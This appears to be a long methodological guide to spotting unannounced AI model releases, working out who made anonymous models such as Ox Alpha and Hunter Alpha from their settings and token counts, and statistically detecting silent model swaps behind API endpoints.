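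Someone watching only DeepSeek's API would have missed this test. An observer can check for such a change by pasting in a document longer than the old limit and asking about details from several parts of it. Correct answers show that the product can use long documents, but not necessarily that the model has a longer context window, because an app can search a document and pass only the relevant pages to the model.

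Attention explains most of the difference between 89 days for Sydney and a few hours for DeepSeek. Reporters who read Chinese were following DeepSeek closely after R1 became famous in January 2025. People abroad could take much longer to notice the same kind of message from a lesser-known Chinese developer.

### China's filing lists

China also publishes official lists of AI services, which have no close equivalent in most countries. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general chatbots. The company submits material that the public does not see, such as its safety assessment, information about its training data and its test questions.

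The public can see a list of filed services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, first published in April 2024 and has added to several times a year since. The list had 117 services at first and 302 by the end of 2024. Each entry gives the service's name, the company and its location, and the filing date. Some provincial offices publish their own lists, which include products that use another company's filed model and go through a simpler registration.

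An observer can compare two editions of a filing list, just as with two copies of a model catalogue. A new entry may reveal a service before its launch, because companies normally complete the filing before they open a chatbot to the public. But the national list comes out too rarely to reveal a week-long test, and the filing date doesn't show when users first had access, because a company may file months before launch or may already have run a small trial.

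The lists also omit the models' size, context window and test results, and generally their version number. A company can replace the model behind a filed chatbot without a new name appearing on the lists, so they would not have revealed any of DeepSeek's four changes. They are better for discovering unfamiliar companies and products than for tracking well-known ones.

The rules apply to services for the public within mainland China, so they do not cover services offered only abroad. They also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer can therefore test a model on a foreign platform without filing it first, if the platform does not serve the mainland public. This can be hard to judge when some people in China can reach the website. A model's absence from the list is no evidence that it does not exist.

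### Models that cross borders

Some Chinese models appear abroad before they appear in China. HappyHorse, the anonymous video model from Alibaba's ATH innovation team, first became known in April 2026 through a ranking run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Someone who followed only Chinese app stores and filing lists would have had no reason to notice it.

According to 极客公园, Chinese developers increasingly release new products on foreign platforms first. After Z.ai's Pony Alpha in February 2026, OpenRouter hosted codenamed early versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro in March and Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI, in April. Publicity on these platforms matters most to developers that, unlike DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team, do not yet have a following abroad. Even observers in Beijing may therefore need to read English-language platforms to find these releases.

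A foreign model can also reach users inside a domestic product. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it was based on another company's model. A user soon found an identifier in the product's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi and trained it further, and one of its founders said leaving this out of the launch post had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor's use of the model was authorised.

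Unlike Ox Alpha, Composer 2 was a known model. Cursor had announced it, but users did not know that it came from Kimi K2.5, which anyone could already download. The origin matters to a customer who restricts suppliers by country, and to a researcher who might otherwise count Composer 2 as evidence that an American company had trained a strong model from scratch.

To try to prevent this kind of confusion at home, Chinese regulators issued a notice in April 2024 telling operators of public AI apps to display the name and filing number of the filed model they use, either prominently or on the product's information page. An observer can look there first, but the label gives the model's filed name, not necessarily the version, and does not show whether the model was built on another company's weights.

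### A working method

An observer first chooses which products and countries to follow. Good candidates are markets where a company has run tests before and countries where it has many users but gets little foreign press coverage. For each product, the observer writes down what the company has publicly said it offers there, which makes unusual complaints easier to recognise. In November 2022 Microsoft had not announced a new chatbot for Bing, so a complaint about one deserved a closer look even if its tone seemed unremarkable.

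Searches should use the words that local users and companies use, because literal translations can mislead. The codename is often unknown or misspelled, so it helps to combine the product's name with local terms for a trial, an update or odd behaviour.

| Search term | Literal meaning | Usual meaning in product news |
|---|---|---|
| 内测 (Chinese) | internal test | an invitation-only test, often with outside users |
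| 灰度测试 (Chinese) | greyscale test | a gradual release to a growing share of users |
| 小版本升级 (Chinese) | small version upgrade | an update under the same product name |
| 匿名公测 (Chinese) | anonymous public test | an open test with the developer's name withheld |
| 套壳 (Chinese) | putting on a shell | presenting another company's model as one's own product |
| uji coba terbatas (Indonesian) | limited trial | a test for selected users or places |

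The term 内测 causes the most trouble. A translation program may render it as "internal test", and an observer who takes that literally may wrongly discard a report of a test that included invited customers.

Local app stores are the next place to look. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, where phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi run their own Android stores. Their version notes can differ from those on Apple's store, and an update may reach one store earlier than another. An observer should save the notes from each store along with the app's version number. Version notes will not reveal a change made only on the developer's servers, as DeepSeek's longer context window may have been, so the observer should also check user forums and support pages regularly.

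An observer may need a local account to see the product directly. Many Chinese services require a mainland phone number, and some products limit use by location. The observer should stay within the terms of service. Buying an account or faking a location could break those terms, put the account's seller at risk and make the finding easy for the developer to dispute. It is usually better to ask a local resident who uses the product legitimately.

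One local correspondent may still miss a staged test. If a company gives a new model to a share p of accounts at random, the chance that at least one of n independent accounts receives it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, one correspondent has a 5% chance, twenty have a 64% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Few observers can recruit 59 correspondents, but thousands of users may mention a change on public forums. Forums are therefore a better place to discover staged tests, and correspondents are more useful for confirming them.

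A correspondent should send a screen recording rather than a single screenshot, and note the time, the app version, the account's region and the exact prompt. For a message in a closed group, copies from two members who do not know each other are better than a single copy. Correspondents in a country with strict controls on information may face risks that the observer does not, so they and the observer should agree beforehand on what the observer will publish and whether to name them. The observer should not ask them for confidential company material.

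Before publishing, the observer needs to check the translation against the original. A second person who reads the language should check the words the claim depends on, especially those that distinguish a plan from a completed release or a guess from a confirmation. In August 2026, for example, 极客公园 described the link between Ox Alpha and Z.ai as the most popular guess (猜测) and said that the company had not claimed the model. An English summary that omitted "guess" would have turned speculation into an attribution. The attribution turned out to be correct, but nobody had confirmed it at the time.

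Recording every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) avoids a false lag of a day between countries. Beijing is eight hours ahead of UTC, so a model uploaded there at 1 a.m. on 29 May appears on 28 May in London and New York. A one-day error is large when the whole unannounced period lasts only two days.

Reports that share a source count as one sighting, even if they are in different languages. In February 2023 a Mastodon post, a tweet, a newsletter and several news articles described the same thread on Microsoft's forum. Gupta's complaint of 23 November and the other user's of 5 December were two separate pieces of evidence, and the articles about them don't add to that count.

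## Working out who made an anonymous model

A common mistake is to attribute an anonymous model to one developer because it shares several traits with that developer's models, without checking how many other developers' models share them. In March 2026, this mistake led many people to suspect that an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha was the next DeepSeek model.

### Hunter Alpha and the DeepSeek theory

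Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March as a free model with no named developer. Its profile page listed one trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens. When journalists tested it for Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), it described itself as a Chinese model and gave May 2025 as its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same date. Chinese media expected DeepSeek to release V4, with about the same size and context window, as early as April.

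Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who had analysed the model, thought the strongest sign was how it reasoned before answering, because a reasoning style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect a model's training. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed and concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because its architecture and handling of tokens differed from those of DeepSeek's existing models.

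Ozkul was right. On 18 March Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, launched a model called MiMo-V2-Pro and described Hunter Alpha as an "early internal test build" of it. Hunter Alpha had been deployed unannounced for seven days. Xiaomi's documentation calls it "an early anonymous version". Xi recommends searching developers' launch material for similar phrases, which can reveal who made older anonymous models that nobody has followed up.

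The matches with DeepSeek were weaker than they looked. The size matched only a rumour about V4, and the larger of the two models that DeepSeek released on 24 April actually has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The rumour was right about the million-token context window, but other developers offered that too. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek and worked on R1, according to RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026). That may explain the similar reasoning style, though nobody has shown that it does.

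A shared trait is evidence for a developer only if it is more common in that developer's models than in everyone else's. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds after seeing the trait = odds before × (chance of the trait if the suspected developer made the model ÷ chance of the trait if someone else did)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer first gives DeepSeek a one in five chance of being the maker, or odds of 1 to 4. V4 is certain to have the large size, the long context window and the May 2025 cutoff, and one in three of the other plausible models has all three. The odds then triple to 3 to 4, or 43%. An observer who treats each trait as separate evidence triples the odds three times and gets 27 to 4, or 87%. That is far too high because the traits tend to occur together. Companies that build flagship models in the same season often choose similar sizes and context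 windows and stop collecting data at about the same time.

Even the one in five chance was probably too high. Xi lists ten anonymous models whose makers later became known. OpenAI made three of them, xAI and Xiaomi two each, and Zhipu, Nvidia and Mistral one each. DeepSeek made none, and it had generally put its name on its quiet releases. People still kept guessing DeepSeek. *GLM-5* records that some had already mistaken Pony Alpha for DeepSeek V4 in February.

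A wrong attribution can also distort later ones. Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha as its own, but five months later, in August 2026, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described it as the debut of DeepSeek's V4. The newsletter gave this as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek had made Ox Alpha.

### Matching the settings

Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, published a protocol in August 2026 that uses evidence a developer cannot easily disguise, and tested it on Ox Alpha while the model was still anonymous. The protocol has four stages: recover the model's settings at launch, match them against a catalogue, compare tokenizers, and check the model's behaviour. For Ox Alpha, this took about a hundred requests and ten thousand prompt tokens, which cost nothing during the free preview.

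Stage 0 uses archived copies of the model's catalogue page, because settings can change between preview and launch. Polaris Alpha, for example, had a context window of 262,144 tokens in preview, but OpenAI launched it as GPT-5.1 with a window of 400,000. An observer who compared only current settings might have ruled OpenAI out. For Ox Alpha, the next stage used the settings from the archived page.

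In stage 1 the observer looks for other models with the same settings. Xi started with all 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 23 August and applied one condition after another.

| Condition added | Models left | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| none | 422 | 100% |
| context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 | 11.4% |
| maximum output of 131,072 tokens | 6 | 1.4% |
| reasoning always on, at maximum effort by default | 3 | 0.7% |
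| text, image and video input | 1 | 0.2% |

The three models in the second-to-last row were Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", which is presumably another name for the newest GLM model. GLM-5.3's entry did not list video input, so the one model left in the last row appears to be Ox Alpha, and that row adds little evidence about who made it. The second-to-last row is more useful because the only other entries with the same context window, output limit and reasoning settings as Ox Alpha were Zhipu's.

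Xi took all six models from the third row into the next stage, since a catalogue can be out of date about which inputs a model accepts. This caution was sensible, because requiring video input would have ruled out GLM-5.3 and therefore the right developer.

Counting the models in OpenRouter's catalogue that share a trait is a better way to judge how rare it is than relying on an impression. In August 2026, about one model in nine had the same context window as Ox Alpha, so that trait alone was weak evidence. Such matches are common partly because developers like powers of two, such as 131,072 (2¹⁷) and 1,048,576 (2²⁰). However, the catalogue leaves out models that OpenRouter does not carry, and a developer can give a new model settings that none of its older ones had.

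### Comparing tokenizers

Developers tend to keep the same tokenizer for several generations of models, so the token counts that endpoints report can help identify a model's family. Most endpoints complicate this by adding hidden instructions to the user's text and counting those tokens too.

If the hidden instructions contain h tokens and the user's text contains u, the endpoint reports h + u. The observer cannot see h, but can send the same text to a second endpoint. If both use the same tokenizer, u is the same for both, and the difference between the two reported counts is

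(h₁ + u) − (h₂ + u) = h₁ − h₂.

The difference should stay the same whatever text the observer sends, because that text cancels out and only the hidden instructions affect the result. This holds if the tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, the hidden instructions do not change, both endpoints report accurate counts, and no token spans the boundary between the instructions and the user's text.

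Xi's measurements show the pattern. The table compares counts recorded for Ox Alpha on 23 August with those for GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August, a day after Z.ai revealed that they were the same model.

| Text sent | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
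| long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Replacing the short Chinese question with the long Chinese text adds 96 tokens to the counts for both Ox Alpha and the released model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The same change in English adds 95 to both. Ox Alpha's hidden instructions were apparently 75 tokens longer than GLM-5.3-Flash's. Z.ai's own service gave the same counts for GLM-5.3-Flash as OpenRouter did, so those counts did not depend on OpenRouter.

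On 23 August GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet available for comparison, so Xi compared Ox Alpha with the older GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2. Xi used three short texts, a long Chinese one and a long English one, and found a difference of 75 tokens every time. According to the technology site KOCPC, a researcher called dax had already found the same difference from GLM-5.3 on 25 sets of prompts. Xi credits the first report to a larger community investigation by Shrey, which involved more than 600 requests to Ox Alpha. Xi contributed a rule for telling a real match from a coincidence.

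### Why short texts mislead

Three models unrelated to GLM also seemed to match Ox Alpha when Xi looked only at short texts. The full set of 20 texts ruled them out.

| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short texts | Difference on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

A short question consists mostly of common words, which many tokenizers split the same way, so the token counts from two different tokenizers can easily differ by a constant amount over a few such questions. A long text contains many more words that they split differently, so the difference varies. Step 3.7 Flash shows how short texts can mislead, because on them it gave exactly the same 75 as GLM. Kimi K3 passed only because Xi's rule for short texts allowed the difference to vary by two tokens.

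Xi therefore accepts a match only if the difference is exactly the same on every text, including at least one long text in each language tested. Both GLM models passed, while the three in the table and three other unrelated models failed. The test compared only eight models with a single anonymous one, so the rule's error rate on other cases is unknown.

One question was left out of a separate run of 16 texts because Ox Alpha's token count for it changed from 105 to 20 between identical requests. Before comparing any candidates, Xi's protocol discards texts for which the anonymous model's count is unstable. The order matters because an observer who drops texts after seeing which candidates fail can make almost any model match.

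A simpler version of the test had already worked on Pony Alpha. On 8 February 2026, three days before Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) compared the model's token counts on 17 short strings with those of four public tokenizers. It measured how much each string added to the count, which removed the effect of the hidden instructions. GLM-4's tokenizer matched on 16 strings, Qwen 2.5's on 11, and those of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 on 10 each.

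Six of the 17 strings, such as "Hello, world!", produced the same token count with all four tokenizers, so only the other 11 could help identify the model. On those, GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha's count ten times, Qwen five times, and DeepSeek and Llama four times each. Unusual strings were the most useful. For example, Pony Alpha used nine tokens for a run of 15 digits, as GLM-4 does, while the others used five or 15. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was on a string of three emoji, which davedean took as a sign that Zhipu had slightly revised its tokenizer for a newer model.

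The token counts pointed to Zhipu but could not show which GLM model this was. davedean inferred that it was GLM-5 from news that Zhipu had said GLM-5 was coming. The guess was reasonable and turned out to be correct.

### How a tokenizer can point to the wrong company

Two models that share a tokenizer should show a constant difference, but this does not prove that one company made both, because companies can use or build on each other's tokenizers. This led some people to suspect Microsoft during the week Ox Alpha was anonymous.

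*What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* first listed evidence for Zhipu, including matching token counts. It then reported that the model used OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer and that suspicion had moved to Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2. The technology site tbreak cited an analysis by the researcher Robert Lukoszko that matched Ox Alpha with Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese developers.

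This is probably because GLM's tokenizer descends partly from OpenAI's. According to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhipu made GLM-4's vocabulary by learning new tokens for Chinese and other languages and merging them with those of OpenAI's cl100k_base. The two tokenizers should therefore split much English text the same way, so an analysis that relied mainly on English could easily confuse them. A long Chinese passage is more likely to distinguish them.

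Endpoints can also report falsified token counts, so an observer should check that the attribution fits the model's behaviour before relying on it.

### Checking the model's behaviour

In stage 3, an observer tests the model's behavior. They can check whether it really accepts images, video or audio, how it responds to settings that control its reasoning, and what its error messages and refusals look like. They can also ask it about recent events to estimate when its knowledge ends. The way Ox Alpha handled images and video was consistent with a GLM model, as were its reasoning controls.

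The knowledge questions were less helpful. Shrey's investigation used them to conclude that Ox Alpha came from the original GLM-5, but the settings pointed to the later GLM-5.3, which was closer to the name Z.ai eventually gave the model. Xi now ranks knowledge tests below settings and tokenizers. Hunter Alpha also supports this ranking, since the cutoff it shared with DeepSeek's chatbot helped mislead people.

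Writing style can support an attribution but is a weak basis for one. Kaiwen Du compared Ox Alpha's answers with those of known models and found GLM-5.3 the closest. According to Tabbit, GLM-5.3 came first in all 4,000 repetitions of the analysis with randomly resampled prompts. The result therefore did not depend on one or two prompts, but the method identified known models correctly only 72.7% of the time when Du tested it on them. GLM-5.2 was also only about 6.6% further from Ox Alpha than GLM-5.3.

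These checks require only ordinary requests, but it is unclear whether OpenRouter's ban on reverse engineering stealth models covers comparing token counts.

### What Xi got right about Ox Alpha

An attribution can be right about the company and wrong about the model, so Xi grades it at four levels. The table lists the evidence relevant to each level and the outcome for Ox Alpha.

| Level | Main evidence | Inference on 23 August | Outcome |
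|---|---|---|---|
| family (developer and generation) | tokenizer | Zhipu's GLM | confirmed |
| version line | settings | GLM-5.3 | confirmed |
| variant, such as a smaller or faster edition | input types and other behaviour | none | Flash |
| exact checkpoint (one particular set of weights) | rarely available | none | not established |

On 26 August Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Readers of Xi's results could not have learned beforehand that it was the Flash variant, or how much it differed from its relatives. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) describes a new architecture with 320 billion parameters, of which the model uses 18 billion at a time. GLM-5.2, whose tokenizer also matched, has 744 billion and uses 40 billion, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Anyone who had estimated Ox Alpha's size or running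 cost from the tokenizer match would have been badly wrong.

The version line was also confirmed partly because of the name Z.ai chose. The company could have sold a model with a new architecture as GLM-5.5 or GLM-6, and the conclusion drawn from the same evidence would then have looked wrong. The conclusion about the model's family is more reliable because it does not depend on how the company numbers its products.

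### How well the protocol has been tested

Ox Alpha is the only model on which Xi ran the whole protocol before the developer came forward and made it possible to check the result. Zhipu was already a leading suspect, so the result was less surprising than it would have been for a model nobody had a theory about. Xi had also not published a prediction beforehand. The protocol has a single author, and nobody else has published a test of it on new anonymous models.

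Xi extended the comparison of launch records to ten earlier models whose makers were known. The declared settings matched the developer's official ones in seven cases. In two more, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, the context window differed from GPT-4.1's by exactly 1,000 tokens, or 0.1%. Polaris Alpha matched only partly, but no record pointed to the wrong developer.

These ten cases show that developers mostly declare a preview's settings truthfully. They do not show that an observer could have identified the developer from those settings, because Xi knew the answers from the start and most of the records already included the true model's name. The sample also excludes models with no archived record or no known maker, which are harder to identify. Xi acknowledges both limits and does not claim a general success rate.

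### Why asking the model does not work

The obvious test is to ask a model who made it. Users asked Ox Alpha about 300 times, often with prompts meant to trick it, but according to Xi they got no credible answer. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports that the model once named GLM after a leading prompt, but leading prompts can also produce false answers.

A developer can easily prevent an honest answer about who made a model by telling the model in its hidden instructions to use only its codename. After its identity was revealed, GLM-5.3-Flash readily identified itself as a GLM model from Z.ai when asked the same questions as before. Hunter Alpha described itself as Chinese, which was true but fitted both DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When asked who had made it, it replied that it knew only its name, size and context window.

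A model that does give a name may be wrong. Xi notes that models from the GLM family have called themselves Claude when people ran them on their own computers, probably because developers train on internet text, which includes many answers written by other companies' models. Models can also be wrong about their own settings. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about a tenth of the real figure.

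### Recognising a model by its answers

Some researchers look for patterns in a model's answers and ignore its description of itself. Pasquini and colleagues published the best-known tool for this, LLMmap, in 2025. It sends the model eight carefully chosen questions and passes the answers to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which answers are typical of each model. In a test on 42 models it had been trained to recognise, LLMmap correctly identified more than 95%.

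A classifier can only choose among models it has examples of, so at best it can match an unreleased model to a closely related one. LLMmap's examples come from 52 models available before July 2024, almost none of them from Chinese companies, so it was unlikely to identify the anonymous models of 2026.

Xi put LLMmap's eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three answers were not all the same. Catalogue settings separated the two versions, but the style of their answers and the way they refused requests did not. The test is narrow, because language models often word the same answer differently and a classifier trained on newer models might cope with that. Xi therefore limits the conclusion to models released after a classifier's training examples were collected.

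Newer methods may do better. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, study how to identify the model behind an anonymous chatbot, focusing on scams. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, compares the distribution of single-token answers, a method better suited to checking whether an endpoint runs the advertised model. An observer still needs something to compare the answers with in order to name a suspect.

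### When to say "cannot attribute"

Sometimes the evidence fits too many models, or the observer cannot get the evidence that would tell them apart. Xi faced the first problem with a delisted text model called Aurora (not the image model of the same name). The only setting available for comparison was its context window of 128,000 tokens, and so many models shared that size that Xi declined to name a developer.

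Big Pickle, the long-running anonymous model on OpenCode, presented the second problem. Its 200,000-token context window matched GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 but not GLM-5.2, which has a million. Xi could not get usable token counts from the service, and so could not run the tokenizer test. With low to medium confidence, Xi named GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 as the candidates most consistent with the evidence. As of 28 August 2026, nobody had claimed the model.

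The dates are another reason for caution. Big Pickle appeared on 18 November 2025, almost three months before Zhipu announced GLM-5. If the attribution is right, either Zhipu had an early version of GLM-5 in public use that November, or somebody has since changed the model behind the name.

A company's first model is especially hard to attribute because there may be no earlier related model to match it to. For example, comparing Union Alpha with every well-known model family could have ruled some of them out, but would not have identified Unbiased as the maker.

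"Cannot attribute" is useful only if the observer gives reasons, because an observer who always declines to attribute a model will never be wrong. A good statement gives the level of the attribution, the confidence at that level, the candidates ruled out and the missing evidence. For Ox Alpha on 23 August, it could have read: "This is very likely a Zhipu GLM model and probably related to GLM-5.3. Its variant and size are unknown, and the company has not confirmed the attribution." For Hunter Alpha, a careful observer without a tokenizer comparison could have said that the model was probably Chinese and that its maker was unknown.

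## Detecting a silent change behind a familiar name

A silent change may leave no trace in a model catalogue, because the name, price and published settings can all stay the same. On 12 August 2024 OpenAI posted on X that ChatGPT had been running a new GPT-4o model "since last week". For several days before the post, people had been using the changed model under the old name, with only its answers as evidence of the change. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that users tended to prefer the update and that it was not a new frontier-class model, but did not describe in detail how the answers differed.

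A single answer proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. The observer therefore collects many answers, collects many more later, and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same model. The observer starts by assuming that both sets come from the same distribution, and rejects that assumption only if they differ by more than chance would explain. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it reports a change when there was none, and its power is how often it detects a real one.

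### Saved answers or a reference model

An observer can run an open-weight model at any time to produce as many reference answers as they need. Testing a hosting company's answers against these shows whether the company is serving the published weights.

When a company silently replaces a closed model such as GPT-4o, the old weights stay inside the company and the old endpoint runs the new model. Observers can then compare the new model only with answers they saved before the change, so monitoring has to begin before there is any reason for suspicion. Observers should save the complete answers along with the prompts, settings and times.

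Developers often sell a dated version of a model, which customers expect to stay fixed, alongside a version whose name ends in "latest", which the developer updates at will. A silent change to the dated version is the more serious finding, because customers chose that version to avoid changes.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that works with either kind of reference. It has four steps.

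1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both sides, using the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the two sets are:
   MMD = average k among earlier answers + average k among later answers − 2 × average k between earlier and later answers.
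4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the earlier answers are "the red cat" and "the red dog", and the later ones are "the old cat" and "the old dog". The two answers within each set match in two word positions, while answers from different sets match in 1.5 on average. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, and two of these give an MMD of 1 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/3, so the apparent switch from "red" to "old" could easily be chance.

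With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5% for detecting watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. In a separate trial, it always detected a swap to a different model unless the two models were closely related. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, its power was 76%. This matters because silent updates usually replace a model with a close relative.

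Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but the observer must have the reference model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, compares each answer with 100 that the reference model gives to the same prompt.

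Every answer first gets a score. At each point in a text, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high. The position of the endpoint's answer among the m = 100 reference answers is

r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) ÷ m,

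where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the hundred. Over n prompts, the values of r should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Four perfectly spaced values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, the lowest possible result for four prompts. Four values bunched near the top (0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99) give 0.94, which suggests that the endpoint keeps choosing words the reference model finds unlikely.

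With 100 prompts, this test did better than the MMD test on most of the substitutions Zhu and colleagues tried. It often detected models quantized to four bits but rarely those quantized to eight. Eight-bit versions may be too similar to the original to distinguish with 100 prompts.

### Asking for a single word

Bruckner's method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. The full set of questions covers numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in four languages, with 40 combinations of task and language in total.

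For each combination, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions p and q. If m is the average of the two,

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If a model's answer was always 42 last month and is now 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31. In Bruckner's measurements of 165 models, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.075, and answers from two different models by 0.489.

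The observer averages the divergence over the questions and reports a mismatch above a chosen threshold. With 240 one-word answers, false alarms and missed mismatches are both about 9.5% at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Using all 40 combinations reduces both to 7.3%. These rates come from telling models apart within one short period, so they may understate the errors for a minor update. Bruckner did not measure how much answers drift over several months. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because their answers are not direct, single-step choices.

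*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng et al., 2026) asks for a list of 294 integers in one request, but uses them to identify models, not to detect changes.

### Counting the answers that do not fit

Companies that honestly host the same model still run it with different settings, and these differences can make a sensitive test wrongly indicate a different model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *API-TAIL* to tolerate these differences and detect hosts that answer most requests with the advertised model and some with a cheaper one. Running the test requires the advertised model's weights.

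For each answer, the observer calculates how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise the model would produce at that point. The observer then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores of all the answers sum as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift all the answers together, but answers from another model still stand out individually.

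Finally, the observer counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the observer runs the model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a number that the count for honest answers exceeds at most 5% of the time in any of them. For short answers from the Qwen model in the study, the threshold was 7 out of 200.

On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below Mei and colleagues' 10% limit. When a different model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings involved the previous release of the advertised model. In one of them, the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 answers, and it did so only 7% of the time when the old release wrote a quarter of them. Successive versions of the same model were harder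 to tell apart than unrelated models, as in the trial with Llama 3 and 3.1.

### Watching a closed model

An observer of a closed model has only saved answers to compare against, so a useful test must be cheap enough to run continually. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) build such a test from prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. When two are tied, rounding errors and server load can decide between them, and a tiny change in the weights can make the model consistently choose one.

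The B3IT method needs no knowledge of the model to find suitable prompts. It sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differed. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check collects three new answers per prompt.

Reporting a change whenever one of the two tokens fails to reappear would cause false alarms. If both tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same with probability 2 × (½)³ = 25% even when nothing has changed. With ten answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. B3IT addresses these false alarms by averaging over several prompts. On live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

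Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host Together AI confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which said that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Customers who did not read the changelog would have seen only the old name.

Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x", average the log-probability of each possible next token and compare the averages over time. The test can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the necessary data.

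| Test | Reference | Cost | Power | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | weights or saved answers | about 250 answers; under $1 | median 77.4% for quantization and watermarks | 5% by design |
| Rank-based uniformity | weights | 100 answers, plus 10,000 generated locally | averaged over all shares of replaced answers: 39–64% for four-bit versions, 5–13% for eight-bit | 6–9% for the same model on another graphics card |
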